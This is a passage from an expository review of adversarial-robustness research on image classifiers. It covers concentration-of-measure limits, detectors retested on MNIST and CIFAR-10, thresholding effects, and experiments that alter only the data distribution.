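This result is compatible with Gilmer and colleagues' theorem, which allows a model's errors to be far away when they are this rare. The budget of 0.0375 is also small, since the theorem would allow that mean distance even at 80% accuracy. Garg and colleagues add a method that provably finds a robust solution, whereas ordinary training often didn't.

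*Exploiting Excessive Invariance Caused by Norm-Bounded Adversarial Robustness*, by Jacobsen, Behrmann and colleagues (2019), describes a different kind of failure. Their classifier measures a point's length from 490 of its coordinates and ignores the other ten. It is almost always right on random points. No attack that stays on the inner sphere can fool it, because ignoring coordinates can only reduce the measured length. This classifier would therefore get a perfect score on the test Gilmer and colleagues used to compare their 60 models, which covered only the inner sphere.

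An attacker can take a point on the outer sphere and move length into the ignored coordinates until the length left in the others is small enough for the classifier to label the point "inner". An attacker can also start from a point on the inner sphere and increase its length in the ignored coordinates, by about 0.7 for a typical point, until it is on the outer sphere. The classifier still labels it "inner", even though its true class has changed. Jacobsen and colleagues call this an invariance-based adversarial example.

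They then tested whether the same failure carried over to MNIST. They altered digits to look more like another class, within the usual L-infinity budget of 0.3, and asked 40 people to label the results. In 21% of cases, the attack changed the digit that people saw. On those images, networks trained to be robust agreed with the people less than 5% of the time. The usual scoring would count the networks' answers as correct, because it rests on the assumption that no change within the budget alters the digit.

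The spheres can also produce failures of their own. Nagarajan and Kolter had found a network that classified new points well but misclassified every training point after they moved it straight in or out to the other sphere. Bachmann, Moosavi-Dezfooli and Hofmann (2021), in *Uniform Convergence, Adversarial Spheres and a Simple Remedy*, traced this to a mismatch between the data and the architecture. In a ReLU network without bias terms (constants added to each layer's sums), multiplying the input by 1.3 multiplies the output by 1.3, so the output's sign, which decides the class, stays the same. The two classes differ only in their distance from the center, which such a network can't use. Adding a large enough constant at the output removed the problem. Bachmann and colleagues therefore question whether the failure matters for realistic data, where direction also carries information.

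### Testing the limit on MNIST

A proof about the spheres holds for every model, but only for points spread evenly over a sphere, so it gives no information about handwritten digits until someone checks how the digits are spread. Gilmer and colleagues checked this themselves.

The researchers looked for a set that contains 1% of MNIST images but is, on average, as far as possible from the images. If every set of that size were close to the images on average, something like the theorem would hold for MNIST. They took the direction in which the images vary most and chose the 1% of training images furthest along it. The resulting region also held 1% of the test images, and the mean L2 distance from a test image to the region was 6.59. For an ordinary convolutional network with an error rate of 0.7%, the mean distance to an error was 1.3.

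So it is geometrically possible for a model with about as many errors to have them five times further away. No trained model makes its errors in that far-off region, but the fact that such a region is possible shows that the error rate and the spread of the data don't explain the network's 1.3. The spheres look the same in every direction, whereas most of the variation in MNIST lies in about 100 of its 784 directions.

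The adversarially trained MNIST network of Mądry and colleagues also breaks the pattern. Its error rate was 1.4%, twice that of the ordinary network, but its errors were at an estimated distance of 5.0, a figure that comes from attacks and so is probably somewhat larger than the true distance. A higher error rate on the spheres lowers the maximum distance to the errors, but adversarial training on MNIST moved the errors farther away without reducing their number. The conclusion that robustness requires better accuracy therefore doesn't carry over to MNIST. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), a text on the theory of deep learning, accordingly treats the sphere result as "a warning about geometry" and considers it unlikely to explain practical adversarial examples by itself.

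### Are adversarial examples inevitable?

Other researchers have used concentration of measure to prove results for much wider families of distributions. The best known are in *Are Adversarial Examples Inevitable?*, by Shafahi, Huang and colleagues (2018). They treat an image as a point in a cube, with every pixel value between 0 and 1, and consider any class to which the classifier assigns at most half of the cube. A random image from that class is either misclassified or has an adversarial example within L2 distance ε, with a probability of at least:

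1 − U · exp(−πε²) / (2πε)

This version corrects a slip in the exponent of the published statement. U is the class's highest density anywhere in the cube, and it equals 1 if the images are spread evenly, like random noise. Unlike Gilmer and colleagues' theorem, the result covers even a classifier that makes no errors on clean images.

At the usual CIFAR-10 budget of 0.5, the formula guarantees that the attacker succeeds on at least 85% of images if U is 1, but it guarantees nothing if U is 7. A density of 7 is very low for a class of pictures. If each of the 3,072 values in a CIFAR-10 image were limited to half of its range, U would be at least 2 to the power 3,072. For points on concentric spheres, U is infinite because a surface has no volume, so the formula is consistent with the finding that the quadratic network had no adversarial examples.

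The same formula applies to L-infinity budgets, but these are much smaller numbers, and at 8/255 it gives no guarantee even for random noise. Shafahi and colleagues derive a tighter version for classes that occupy a small part of the cube, but they acknowledge that inevitability is harder to prove under the L-infinity norm, which most experiments use.

They also acknowledge that the limit may not apply if real images lie on surfaces with few dimensions, or if a classifier can answer "don't know" over most of the cube. They call the question in their title "ill-posed" because the limit depends on the dataset, the norm and the attacker's strength.

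Shafahi and colleagues' own experiments suggest that dimension matters less than the formula might imply. They enlarged MNIST by replacing each pixel with a block of identical pixels, and proved that doubling the width and height exactly doubles the L2 change needed to defeat the best possible classifier, so the change needed stays the same relative to the size of the image. Adversarially trained networks matched this prediction, but ordinary ones became more vulnerable. They also compared MNIST at 56×56 pixels, which has 3,136 values, with CIFAR-10, which has 3,072. The CIFAR-10 classifiers were far easier to fool, with or without adversarial training. They attribute this to CIFAR-10's greater complexity, which spreads its classes more widely and lowers U. That is plausible, but photographs and digits differ in many other ways, and comparing two datasets can't show which difference is responsible.

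### Measuring concentration in real images

Researchers can also use a dataset to estimate how much vulnerability is unavoidable because of concentration. In *Empirically Measuring Concentration*, Mahloujifar, Zhang and colleagues (2019) asked how robust a classifier could be if it had to get a given share of images wrong. They searched for the error region of that size that had the fewest other images within the perturbation budget of it. To do this, they covered dense clusters of images with boxes and placed the errors outside the boxes.

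They set the error rate at about that of Mądry and colleagues' networks. On MNIST, at a budget of 0.3, they found an error region that would put 8.28% of images within reach of an error, compared with 10.70% for the real network. On CIFAR-10, at 8/255, the corresponding figures were 29.21% and 52.96%. Concentration therefore couldn't explain all of the CIFAR-10 network's vulnerability, but the MNIST network seemed close to the best possible.

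A search like this has the same weakness as an attack: a better one may find a lower figure. Prescott, Zhang and Evans (2021), in *Improved Estimation of Concentration Under ℓp-Norm Distance Metrics Using Half Spaces*, searched instead among half-spaces, regions on one side of a flat boundary. They first tried both methods on artificial Gaussian data for which they could calculate the right answer, 25.95%. Their own search gave 26.37% and the earlier one 89.75%. On images it also found much lower figures:

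| Dataset and L-infinity budget | Required error rate | Within reach of an error, Mahloujifar and colleagues | Within reach of an error, Prescott and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, 0.3 | 1% | 7.24% | 1.75% |
| Fashion-MNIST, 0.3 | 5% | 17.46% | 8.01% |
| CIFAR-10, 8/255 | 5% | 18.13% | 6.28% |

The apparent near-match on MNIST therefore came mostly from the weaker search. On all three datasets, concentration forces a classifier to be only slightly more vulnerable than its clean error rate already makes it. This is strong evidence against concentration as the main cause of adversarial examples on these benchmarks, but it doesn't show that anyone can train such a robust classifier. Prescott and colleagues define theirs to output the true label everywhere outside the error region, and note that it may not be learnable.

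These benchmarks have small images, and concentration might matter more at higher resolutions. Malekzadeh Goradel, Pancino and colleagues (2026), in *The Role of Input Dimensionality in the Emergence and Targeted Control of Adversarial Examples*, tested this on photographs of seeds, photographs of food, and AI-generated pictures sorted by the program that made them. (Their summary of earlier work credits Gilmer and colleagues with a result about optimal classifiers, which is a mistake: the theorem needs the classifier to make errors.)

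Malekzadeh Goradel and colleagues started with the assumption about U. For each class, they estimated the volume of the smallest box that holds all its images and is aligned with the directions in which the images vary. The volume shrank at least exponentially as the number of pixel values grew. At 32×32 pixels, the average class of seeds occupied about e^(−0.8n) of the cube, where n is the number of values. At that density, Shafahi and colleagues' formula guarantees nothing unless the attacker can change each value by about half its range, enough to turn any picture grey. Real attacks needed changes of about 1% of the range or less. The volume estimates are rough, since Malekzadeh Goradel and colleagues had to add tens of thousands of rotated, cropped and filtered copies to have enough images per class. But the gap is so wide that a more accurate estimate would be unlikely to make the guarantee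 apply to changes as small as those in real attacks.

The theory gave no prediction, so they measured the effect of resolution. They trained 192 networks, covering four architectures with and without three defences, on the same pictures at four resolutions from 64×64 to 400×400. For the most robust network at each resolution, they recorded the mean squared change per pixel value that made 90% of attacks succeed. From the lowest resolution to the highest, this change fell by a factor of about 6 for food and more than 20 for AI-generated pictures. Higher resolution made attacks easier on all three datasets, even though the inevitability theorem doesn't apply to them.

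"Easier" here means that a smaller change per value is enough. The total L2 length of the change grew by a factor of 1.3 to 2.7, because the largest pictures have 39 times as many values as the smallest. The change per value is still the more natural comparison, because simply enlarging a picture would not affect it for the best possible classifier.

Malekzadeh Goradel and colleagues leave open whether geometry, the data or the networks cause the trend. One of their architectures uses CLIP, an image network from OpenAI, and rescales every picture to 224×224 pixels before classifying it. Its input therefore stayed the same size, but on the seed pictures, without any defence, the squared change needed to fool it still fell tenfold. For that network at least, the cause must be something other than input size, perhaps the finer detail in the sharper pictures.

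## Defences retested on a second dataset

The simplest way to find out whether a result extends beyond one dataset is to repeat the experiment on another. Carlini and Wagner (2017), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Easily Detected*, did this for ten detectors from seven recent papers. A detector is meant to identify altered images so that the system can reject them instead of having to classify them correctly. Several of these detectors relied on a general claim about adversarial examples, such as that they differ measurably from natural images.

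Carlini and Wagner used MNIST, CIFAR-10 and one strong attack, which searches for the smallest L2 change that makes a network output a chosen wrong class. They first ran it against the classifier alone, as an attacker who didn't know about the detector would, and then adapted it to each detector. The adapted attacks beat all ten. The unadapted attack shows more about how the datasets differ:

| Detector | MNIST | CIFAR-10 |
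|---|---|---|
| Second network trained to spot adversarial examples | 98.5% caught | 70% caught, with 40% false alarms |
| Principal components of the image | clear difference | no difference |
| Principal components of hidden layers (first stage) | 62% caught, 37% false alarms | 56% caught, 40% false alarms |
| Kernel density | worked | failed |
| Dropout uncertainty | 75% caught | 95% caught |
| Statistical test on whole sets of images | failed with 100 images | failed with 10,000 images |

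Four of these six did worse on CIFAR-10, and one did better. The two columns differ in the network as well as the images. For MNIST, Carlini and Wagner used a simple convolutional network with 99.4% clean accuracy, and for CIFAR-10 a ResNet with 91.5%. They also had to rewrite seven of the ten methods because the original researchers hadn't released their code. Even so, a failure on one dataset is enough to refute the claim that a detector works on images in general. Attributing the failure to the dataset takes more evidence, which they found for the principal components detector.

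### The blank border of MNIST

Principal component analysis describes images by the directions in which they vary, ranked from the most variation to the least. *Early Methods for Detecting Adversarial Images* (Hendrycks and Gimpel, 2016) reported that adversarial images have abnormal weight on the lowest-ranked components. Its detector divides each component's value by its usual size and measures how widely the last values vary, which for MNIST meant those from about the 700th of 784 components onward. The detector separated natural from adversarial digits perfectly, and every FGSM image was more than 10 billion standard deviations from the average for natural images.

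Carlini and Wagner traced this large gap to the border of the images. The makers of MNIST shrank each digit to 20×20 pixels and centred it in a 28×28 square, according to *Cold Case* (2019), which reconstructed the process. (Carlini and Wagner give the digit size as 24×24.) Pixels near the edge are therefore almost always exactly zero. The last 74 components consist mostly of these pixels and account for less than 10⁻³⁰ of the variance in the training images.

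Typical attacks make some border pixels slightly positive. The detector divides that small change by its usual size, which is almost zero, so the result is enormous. Those 74 components are most of the 85 or so that Hendrycks and Gimpel's detector used on MNIST, so in effect it was checking for ink in MNIST's blank border. CIFAR-10 photographs have no such border, and Carlini and Wagner found no detectable difference between natural and adversarial images on that dataset.

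Hendrycks and Gimpel had tested CIFAR-10 themselves. Against an iterative attack, their detector gave an adversarial image a higher score than a natural one 92.8% of the time, where guessing would give 50%. It did about as well on Tiny-ImageNet, a third dataset. The attacks were too weak for testing on more datasets to expose the problem. Against the stronger attack, the detector still worked on MNIST because of the border, but it failed on CIFAR-10.

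### Kernel density

Feinman, Curtin and colleagues (2017), in *Detecting Adversarial Samples from Artifacts*, proposed two of the ten detectors. One of them, kernel density estimation, checks whether an image resembles the training images of the class that the network assigned to it. It compares them by the outputs φ of the network's last hidden layer:

score(x) = average over training images s of the assigned class of exp( −‖φ(x) − φ(s)‖² / σ² )

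Here σ sets how quickly the score falls with distance. A low score means the image is unlike the rest of its supposed class, and the detector flags it.

This defence was the most effective of the ten on MNIST. It raised the mean L2 change the attack needed from 2.05 to 3.81, enough for people to begin to notice. On CIFAR-10, the attacker didn't need to adapt at all. Carlini and Wagner compared each test image with its closest adversarial example, and 80% of the time the adversarial example scored as more likely than the original.

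Feinman and colleagues had reported the opposite on CIFAR-10, where the score fell for 92.4% of their adversarial examples. They had used a 12-layer convolutional network with 82.6% clean accuracy, and a version of the attack that limits the number of pixels changed rather than the L2 length of the change. Both teams used CIFAR-10, so their disagreement must come from the network, the attack or some detail of the implementation. The retest therefore refutes the general claim for this detector, but it is weaker evidence that the earlier success depended on MNIST.

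Carlini and Wagner suggest that the method suits MNIST because it works much like a nearest-neighbour classifier, which gives an image the label of the most similar training image. Schott, Rauber and colleagues (2018), in *Towards the first adversarially robust neural network model on MNIST*, later found that a plain nearest-neighbour classifier kept 53% accuracy on MNIST at an L2 budget of 1.5, compared with 8% for an ordinary convolutional network. That result is consistent with the suggested explanation, but neither team tested the explanation on CIFAR-10.

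### Defences that did better on CIFAR-10

A defence can look better on CIFAR-10 than on MNIST. Feinman and colleagues' other detector classifies the same image many times, each time with different random units of the network switched off (dropout), and flags the image if the outputs vary too much. When attacks weren't adapted to the detector, it caught 75% of them on MNIST and 95% on CIFAR-10.

It also made adapted attacks harder, with a larger relative effect on CIFAR-10. Carlini and Wagner (2017), in *MagNet and "Efficient Defenses Against Adversarial Attacks" are Not Robust*, found further cases of this kind. MagNet and APE-GAN try to turn an altered image back into a natural-looking one before classification. The third defence in that paper trains on noisy images and caps the outputs of the network's units. The table gives the mean L2 change that an attacker needed without and with each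 defence.

| Defence | MNIST | CIFAR-10 |
|---|---|---|
| Dropout uncertainty | 2.05 → 3.68 (+80%) | about 0.2 → 1.1 (about five times) |
| MagNet | 1.64 → 2.25 (+37%) | 0.30 → 0.45 (+50%) |
| Noisy training with capped outputs | 2.04 → 2.58 (+26%) | 0.56 → 0.67 (+20%) |
| APE-GAN | 2.04 → 2.17 (+6%) | 0.43 → 0.72 (+67%) |

Three of the four defences helped more on CIFAR-10 when measured by percentage, but only APE-GAN did when measured by absolute length. Neither measure is clearly right, because an L2 change of 1 doesn't look equally large on a digit and on a photograph. Carlini and Wagner judged even the L2 change of 1.1 needed against dropout to be imperceptible, although it is more than twice the usual CIFAR-10 budget of 0.5.

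The figures for the undefended CIFAR-10 networks in the last three rows also vary, from 0.30 to 0.56, presumably because the networks were different. That is a larger relative difference than any of these three defences made. A defence tested on one CIFAR-10 network could easily rank differently on another.

### The same step on two architectures

One of the ten methods was designed to make attacks harder rather than to detect them. If adversarial examples depend on the low-ranked components, a classifier that uses only the top-ranked ones should be harder to fool. Carlini and Wagner tested this on MNIST with 26 fully connected networks, in which every unit receives input from every unit in the previous layer. Each network used a different number of components, from 9 to all 784. The most robust network used 25, and fooling it required a change to the image nearly three times as large as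 the change needed to fool the network that used all 784.

But an ordinary convolutional network with no defence was both more robust and more accurate. Carlini and Wagner then applied the same step to a convolutional network: they reduced each image to its top components, turned the result back into an image and trained the network on that. This network was no more robust than one trained on the original images.

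Dropping components helped only the fully connected network, which was easier to fool in the first place. An experimenter who had tried only that architecture could have concluded that dropping components makes networks in general much more robust. The comparison between architectures used only MNIST, so a second dataset wasn't needed to find the difference.

### Why thresholding works on MNIST

MNIST is unusual in its pixel values as well as its border. *Robust Classification using Robust Feature Augmentation* (2019) reports that about 82% of the pixels are near 0 (blank paper) and 8% are near 1 (ink), with the rest spread fairly evenly between 0.1 and 0.9. The original scans were pure black and white, and shrinking them introduced the greys.

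A network can exploit this by thresholding, treating every value below 0.5 as 0 and every other value as 1. At the usual L-infinity budget of 0.3, an attacker can raise a blank pixel only to 0.3 and lower an ink pixel only to 0.7, so thresholding removes both changes. Only pixels between 0.2 and 0.8 can cross the threshold, and by the count above those are about 7 or 8% of the total. If pixel values were spread evenly from 0 to 1, 60% could cross. Thresholding leaves a digit legible but would destroy much of the detail in a photograph.

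Mądry and colleagues found that adversarial training had taught their MNIST network something similar. The first layer had 32 filters, but the network used only three, and each of those had a single weight that wasn't zero. Such a filter looks at one pixel at a time and computes:

ReLU(αx − β)

With α = 1 and β = 0.4, for example, the output for a blank pixel stays at zero even after an attacker raises the pixel's value by 0.3. A second network, trained from a different random start, learned the same kind of filter, although nobody had built thresholds into either network.

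Mądry and colleagues then tried to build these features into networks by hand, without adversarial training, but PGD fooled the networks on every test image. So such thresholds aren't enough by themselves. This may be because the filter protects blank pixels but not ink. In the example, lowering an ink pixel from 1 to 0.7 cuts the output from 0.6 to 0.3. Rounding every pixel to 0 or 1 protects both blank and ink pixels.

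Schott and colleagues tested rounding directly by training an ordinary convolutional network on rounded images. They compared it with the same kind of network on unrounded images and with the adversarially trained network from Mądry and colleagues. Each figure below counts an image as robust only if every attack they tried on it failed. The L0 norm is the number of pixels changed.

| Network | Clean accuracy | L-infinity, 0.3 | L2, 1.5 | L0, 12 pixels |
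|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 99.1% | 0% | 8% | 19% |
| Ordinary, rounded input | 98.5% | 64% | 3% | 38% |
| Adversarially trained | 98.8% | 88% | 35% | 0% |

Rounding alone raised accuracy under the L-infinity attacks from 0% to 64%. Schott and colleagues conclude that adversarial training did "not much better than simple input binarization". That is fair for the median image, which took a change of 0.34 to fool either network, but the adversarially trained network was much more accurate at a budget of 0.3. A better attack might also lower the 64% figure, because rounding removes the gradients that most attacks need and Schott and colleagues relied on substitutes for them.

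The gain from rounding disappeared under the L2 norm. An attacker with an L2 budget of 1.5 can move nine blank pixels to the threshold, since nine changes of 0.5 have a combined L2 length of 1.5. Grey pixels need smaller changes. Rounding helps most against an attacker who must make many small changes, as under the L-infinity norm.

Schmidt, Santurkar and colleagues (2018), in *Adversarially Robust Generalization Requires More Data*, explained the advantage with two artificial data distributions. In one, each input value is a class average plus normally distributed noise. In the other, each value is either −1 or +1 and leans slightly toward the value typical of its class. In both, a single training example is enough to learn a classifier with at most 1% error on unaltered inputs. They then proved that:

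- with normally distributed noise, robustness to an L-infinity change of fixed size takes a number of examples that grows roughly with the square root of the number of input values, whatever the learning algorithm
- with two-valued data, one example is still enough for any budget below 1, provided the classifier thresholds its input first

The second result holds because a change smaller than 1 can't turn −1 into a positive number, so thresholding recovers the original input exactly. Without thresholding, a linear classifier again needs many more examples.

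The theory predicts that thresholding helps on MNIST but not on photographs, and Schmidt and colleagues tested both predictions. On MNIST, replacing a network's first layer with fixed thresholding filters gave nearly the best robustness then known at a budget of 0.1, even without adversarial training. On CIFAR-10, adding such filters made no significant difference. These results are stronger evidence than the difference in scores between the two datasets, because the researchers varied thresholding itself. CIFAR-10 still differs from MNIST in many other ways, so a stricter test would binarise or smooth the images of a single dataset.

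A network that thresholds its input can also get a good score for the wrong reason. Jacobsen and colleagues built a simple MNIST model that resists L-infinity changes of up to about 0.5. They then altered digits so that people read them as different numbers but thresholding still produced the same image as before. The model gave the original and altered digits the same label with high confidence.

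Thresholding can also cause gradient masking, because the gradient is zero wherever a filter's output is stuck at zero. Mądry and colleagues' attacks suggested that the median L2 change needed to fool their MNIST network was more than 5. Schott and colleagues' estimate fell to 1.4 when they used an attack that doesn't need gradients. *Adversarial Robustness Against the Union of Multiple Perturbation Models* (2019) also reports thresholding filters in later adversarially trained MNIST networks, but finds no consistent relation between their number and gradient masking. Counting these filters therefore can't replace testing with attacks that don't need gradients.

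### What replaced MNIST

In their study of ten detectors, one of Carlini and Wagner's recommendations was to "evaluate on more than MNIST". They had found that defences tested only on MNIST usually failed on CIFAR-10 in one of three ways: the classifier wasn't accurate there, the defence couldn't stop even FGSM, or it was weaker than the other defences. They considered CIFAR-10 a reasonable test for the time being, but thought researchers might later need harder datasets such as ImageNet.

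CIFAR-10 became the standard dataset for testing defences. Croce and colleagues launched RobustBench, a public ranking of models, in 2020. It runs AutoAttack on submitted models, and its most commonly reported leaderboard uses CIFAR-10 with an L-infinity budget of 8/255. Some robustness studies, such as Durgule's, use Fashion-MNIST, which its creators intended as a harder replacement for MNIST.

*Binarization as an Attack Surface in Weightless Neural Networks* (2026) still uses MNIST, to study networks that convert their inputs to bits and look up the patterns in memory. Some of its comparisons change only the conversion to bits, which is a good way to isolate the effect of values crossing a threshold. But few MNIST pixels are close to the middle of the range, so small changes might push pixel values across a threshold much more often in photographs.

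CIFAR-10 doesn't share the two peculiarities that made MNIST misleading. Carlini and Wagner found nothing like MNIST's blank border, and Schmidt and colleagues found no benefit from thresholding. A different problem is that robust accuracy on CIFAR-10 seems to level off near 90%. In *Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies*, Bartoldson, Diffenderfer and colleagues (2024) estimated this limit by training networks of many sizes on up to 100 million generated images and extrapolating the trend. They projected that the limit would remain even with unlimited computing power and perfect generated images.

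Bartoldson and colleagues then showed people the images that had fooled their best network, and estimated that people would also score about 90% under AutoAttack. In about 10% of cases, the attack had changed the picture enough that the original label no longer fitted. A network that scored 100% would therefore give some images labels that people reject, as Jacobsen and colleagues' model did with digits. The study of people was small, and all the networks behind the extrapolation were WideResNets, so another architecture might level off at a different accuracy. The limit doesn't affect today's rankings much, because the best networks are still well below it, at 74% in Bartoldson and colleagues' paper and 75.28% in Bunzel's survey.

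Lorenz, Straßel and colleagues (2021), in *Is RobustBench/AutoAttack a suitable Benchmark for Adversarial Robustness?*, object on different grounds that CIFAR-10 results may not carry over to larger images. They trained a simple detector to spot attacked images from their frequencies, meaning how much of each image consists of coarse or fine patterns. The detector missed none of AutoAttack's images on CIFAR-10. On ImageNet, it missed 11% at 32×32 pixels and about 4% at 64×64. It missed around half of the images from two other attacks, which look for the smallest change that fools the model.

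Lorenz and colleagues conclude that AutoAttack at 8/255 is unrealistically strong and easy to detect, and becomes easier to detect as images get larger. But they didn't adapt the attacks to their detector, and adapted attacks had evaded all ten detectors in Carlini and Wagner's study. They also attacked only ordinarily trained networks of one architecture. They didn't test whether the most robust models on CIFAR-10 are also the most robust on larger images, which would require robust models trained on both.

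## Experiments that change only the data

Retesting a defence on a second dataset can show that a result depends on the data, but rarely which feature of the data matters. MNIST and CIFAR-10, for example, differ in subject, colour, size and pixel values. Ding, Lui and colleagues (2019) made a cleaner comparison in *On the Sensitivity of Adversarial Robustness to Input Data Distributions*. They altered every image in a dataset while keeping its subject recognisable, then trained and tested a new network on the altered version. The labels, number of images, architecture, training recipe and perturbation budget stayed the same, but robust accuracy on CIFAR-10 still rose by more than 36 percentage points.

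### Why clean error doesn't determine robust error

Ding and colleagues start with the lowest clean error that any classifier could achieve on a given kind of data. Transforming every image with an invertible map, which never turns two different images into the same one, does not change this minimum, because a classifier can undo the map and then apply its old rule. The lowest possible robust error can change, because the attacker alters the image after the map, and the map may have moved images of different classes closer together.

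Their example uses images made of d random values, each equally likely to fall anywhere between 0 and 1. Consider two rules for the label:

- One-pixel rule: the image belongs to class 1 if its first value is above 1/2.
- Average rule: the image belongs to class 1 if the average of all its values is above 1/2.

An invertible map turns the first problem into the second, and a classifier that applies the right rule makes no clean errors on either. Under an L-infinity budget of ε, its robust error is:

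one-pixel rule: 2ε

average rule: at least 1 − 1/(4dε²)

For a CIFAR-10-sized image, d is 3,072, and the usual budget of ε = 8/255 is about 0.0314. Under the one-pixel rule, the attacker succeeds only if the first value is within 0.0314 of 1/2, which is true of about 6% of images. Under the average rule, 4dε² is about 12.1, so the attacker succeeds on at least 92% of images.

The true figure for the average rule is practically 100%. The sum of 3,072 such values has a mean of 1,536 and a standard deviation of 16. An attacker who shifts every value by 0.0314 moves the sum by about 96, or six standard deviations. Goodfellow and colleagues described this effect for linear models, in which many tiny shifts add up.

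Both figures describe the classifier with the best clean accuracy, which may not be the most robust. Under the average rule, a classifier that gave every image the same label would have a robust error of only 50%. The map in the example also rearranges images far more drastically than any ordinary change to a photograph. So the example proves that clean error doesn't determine robust error, but it doesn't show whether milder changes to real images matter.

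A test on MNIST suggests that changing only the data can change how robust a network is. Ding and colleagues rounded every pixel to 0 or 1 and trained a network with a method that also produces proofs of robustness. The network's clean accuracy was 97.65%, and they could prove that its robust error was at most 3.00%. With the same method on the original digits, they could prove only that the error was at most 37.70%. No attack was involved, so a weak attack can't explain the difference, but some of it may arise because networks trained on grey pixels are harder to prove robust.

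### Saturated photographs and smoothed digits

Most MNIST pixels are close to black or white, whereas CIFAR-10 pixels take values across the whole range. Ding and colleagues made each dataset more like the other in this respect. For CIFAR-10 they used saturation, which pushes each value x toward 0 or 1:

new value = 1/2 + 1/2 · sign(2x − 1) · |2x − 1|^(2/p)

At p = 2 the image stays the same. A pixel value of 0.7 becomes 0.82 at p = 4, 0.95 at p = 16, and 1 at infinite p. The MNIST experiments used smoothing, which replaces a pixel with the average of the block of pixels around it whenever that average is higher. This gives the digits soft grey edges.

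The researchers trained a small convolutional network on each version of MNIST and a WideResNet on each version of CIFAR-10. The perturbation budget was 0.3 for MNIST and 8/255 for CIFAR-10.

| Version | Clean accuracy, ordinary training | Clean accuracy, adversarial training | Robust accuracy, adversarial training |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, rounded to 0 or 1 | 98.5% | 98.9% | 98.1% |
| MNIST, original | 99.3% | 99.2% | 95.1% |
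| MNIST, smoothed over 5×5 blocks | 99.0% | 98.7% | 89.6% |
| MNIST, smoothed over 8×8 blocks | 99.0% | 97.9% | 83.1% |
| CIFAR-10, p = 1 (values pulled toward grey) | 93.8% | 77.5% | 33.0% |
| CIFAR-10, original | 95.0% | 85.4% | 43.2% |
| CIFAR-10, p = 4 | 93.8% | 80.4% | 64.0% |
| CIFAR-10, p = 16 | 92.9% | 79.9% | 79.4% |
| CIFAR-10, fully saturated | 80.3% | 80.0% | 79.7% |

Full saturation raised the adversarially trained network's robust accuracy on CIFAR-10 from 43.2% to 79.7%, while its clean accuracy fell only from 85.4% to 80.0%. But the ordinary network lost almost 15 points of clean accuracy, so full saturation destroys information that a classifier could use. The version with p = 16 gives a fairer comparison because the ordinary network lost only about 2 points. Robust accuracy was still 36 points higher than on the original photographs.

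Ding and colleagues measured robust accuracy only with PGD, and used just ten steps on CIFAR-10, so the figures are probably somewhat too high. But a weak attack can't explain the main result. Thresholding would undo any change of 8/255 to a fully saturated image, so a network that thresholded its input would be as accurate under attack as on clean images. The table shows that about 80% clean accuracy is possible on these images, so about 80% robust accuracy is possible too.

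In these experiments the attacker changes the image after saturation, so the results don't show that saturating photographs protects a classifier. An attacker who could alter the original photograph would push mid-grey pixels past the midpoint, and saturation would magnify the change. Schmidt and colleagues' thresholding filters failed on CIFAR-10, which is consistent with this.

At p = 16, adversarial training also lowered clean accuracy by 13 points, probably because the ordinary network uses small differences that an attacker can erase. Original values of 0.7 and 0.9 become about 0.95 and 0.99, and an attacker who can change each by 8/255 can make them equal. An adversarially trained network has to learn to classify images without relying on such differences.

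### Brightness, edges and "harder" datasets

Ordinary changes in image brightness also affect robust accuracy. Ding and colleagues applied gamma correction, which raises every pixel value to a power γ. A γ of 0.6 brightens a mid-grey value of 0.5 to 0.66, and a γ of 1.4 darkens it to 0.38. Between these settings, the clean accuracy of ordinary networks on CIFAR-10 hardly changed, but the clean and robust accuracy of adversarially trained networks varied widely. Two laboratories that photographed the same objects at different exposures could therefore report different robustness for the same method.

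Ding and colleagues also compared Fashion-MNIST, the intended harder replacement for MNIST, with a version they had passed through an edge detector, which leaves only the outlines of the clothes. With ordinary training, the outlines were harder to classify (88.3% clean accuracy, compared with 92.7% for the full pictures). With adversarial training, they were much easier:

| Dataset | Clean accuracy | Robust accuracy |
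|---|---|---|
| Fashion-MNIST | 81.2% | 65.3% |
| Fashion-MNIST, edges only | 87.2% | 86.6% |

The outlines leave out shading and texture, which help to tell similar garments apart, so a classifier makes more mistakes on them even without an attacker. But each pixel is either on or off, so a small change does little damage. The full pictures contain more information, much of it in shades of grey that an attacker can alter. A defence could do well on the outlines mainly because small changes have little effect there, as happened with defences on MNIST. Clean accuracy is therefore a poor guide to whether a new dataset will be a harder test of robustness.

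### Explanations that Ding and colleagues tested

Saturation limits the attacker because a pixel that is already white can't become whiter, which removes half of its permitted range. For a whole CIFAR-10 image, full saturation shrinks the volume of permitted changes by a factor of roughly 2 to the power 2,988. To test whether this explained the gain in robustness, Ding and colleagues let the attack push values below black and above white. Robust accuracy fell only from 79.7% to 79.4% on fully saturated CIFAR-10 and from 98.1% to 96.1% on rounded MNIST, so the smaller range explains very little of the gain.

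Saturation also moves images of different classes farther apart. Ding and colleagues measured this by taking the L2 distances from each image to its nearest neighbours in other classes, then averaging over the images closest to another class. Across their datasets, robust accuracy generally rose with this distance. They then reduced the contrast of the original and rounded MNIST digits until their classes were the same distance apart as those of the digits smoothed over 5×5 blocks. Robust accuracy still differed, at 89.6% for the smoothed digits, 94.9% for the lower-contrast original digits, and 98.5% for the lower-contrast rounded digits, so distance alone does not explain robustness.

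The last figure makes sense if robustness depends on whether an attacker can move pixels past a threshold. Reducing the contrast moved the rounded values from 0 and 1 to about 0.1 and 0.9. A budget of 0.3 is too small to move either value past 0.5, so thresholding would still undo the attack. Smoothing creates many more grey pixels that the attacker can move past the threshold. Ding and colleagues did not test this explanation separately.

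Perhaps the less robust versions simply need larger networks. The next table shows robust accuracy for WideResNets of three widths on CIFAR-10.

| Relative width | Original, training images | Original, test images | Fully saturated, test images |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.25 | 32.4% | 35.0% | 69.2% |
| 1 | 50.4% | 45.5% | 75.8% |
| 4 | 90.3% | 43.2% | 79.7% |

The widest network resisted attacks on most of its training photographs, but on test photographs it did slightly worse than the middle-width one. The gap between the two versions was at least 30 points at every width. This makes it less likely that the effect of saturation is specific to one network, though all three belong to the same family. On the smoothed digits, too, robust accuracy stopped improving reliably once the network reached its standard size or twice that.

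The fourth explanation, a shortage of training images, fits CIFAR-10 better than MNIST. Ding and colleagues trained networks on 1,000, 3,000, 9,000 and 27,000 images and on the full training set. On MNIST, robust accuracy levelled off by 27,000 images, so more digits would probably not make the smoothed versions as robust as the rounded version. On CIFAR-10, it was still rising with the full set of 50,000 photographs. They concluded that none of the four explanations fully accounts for why robustness is so sensitive to the data.

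### Image content and the classification task

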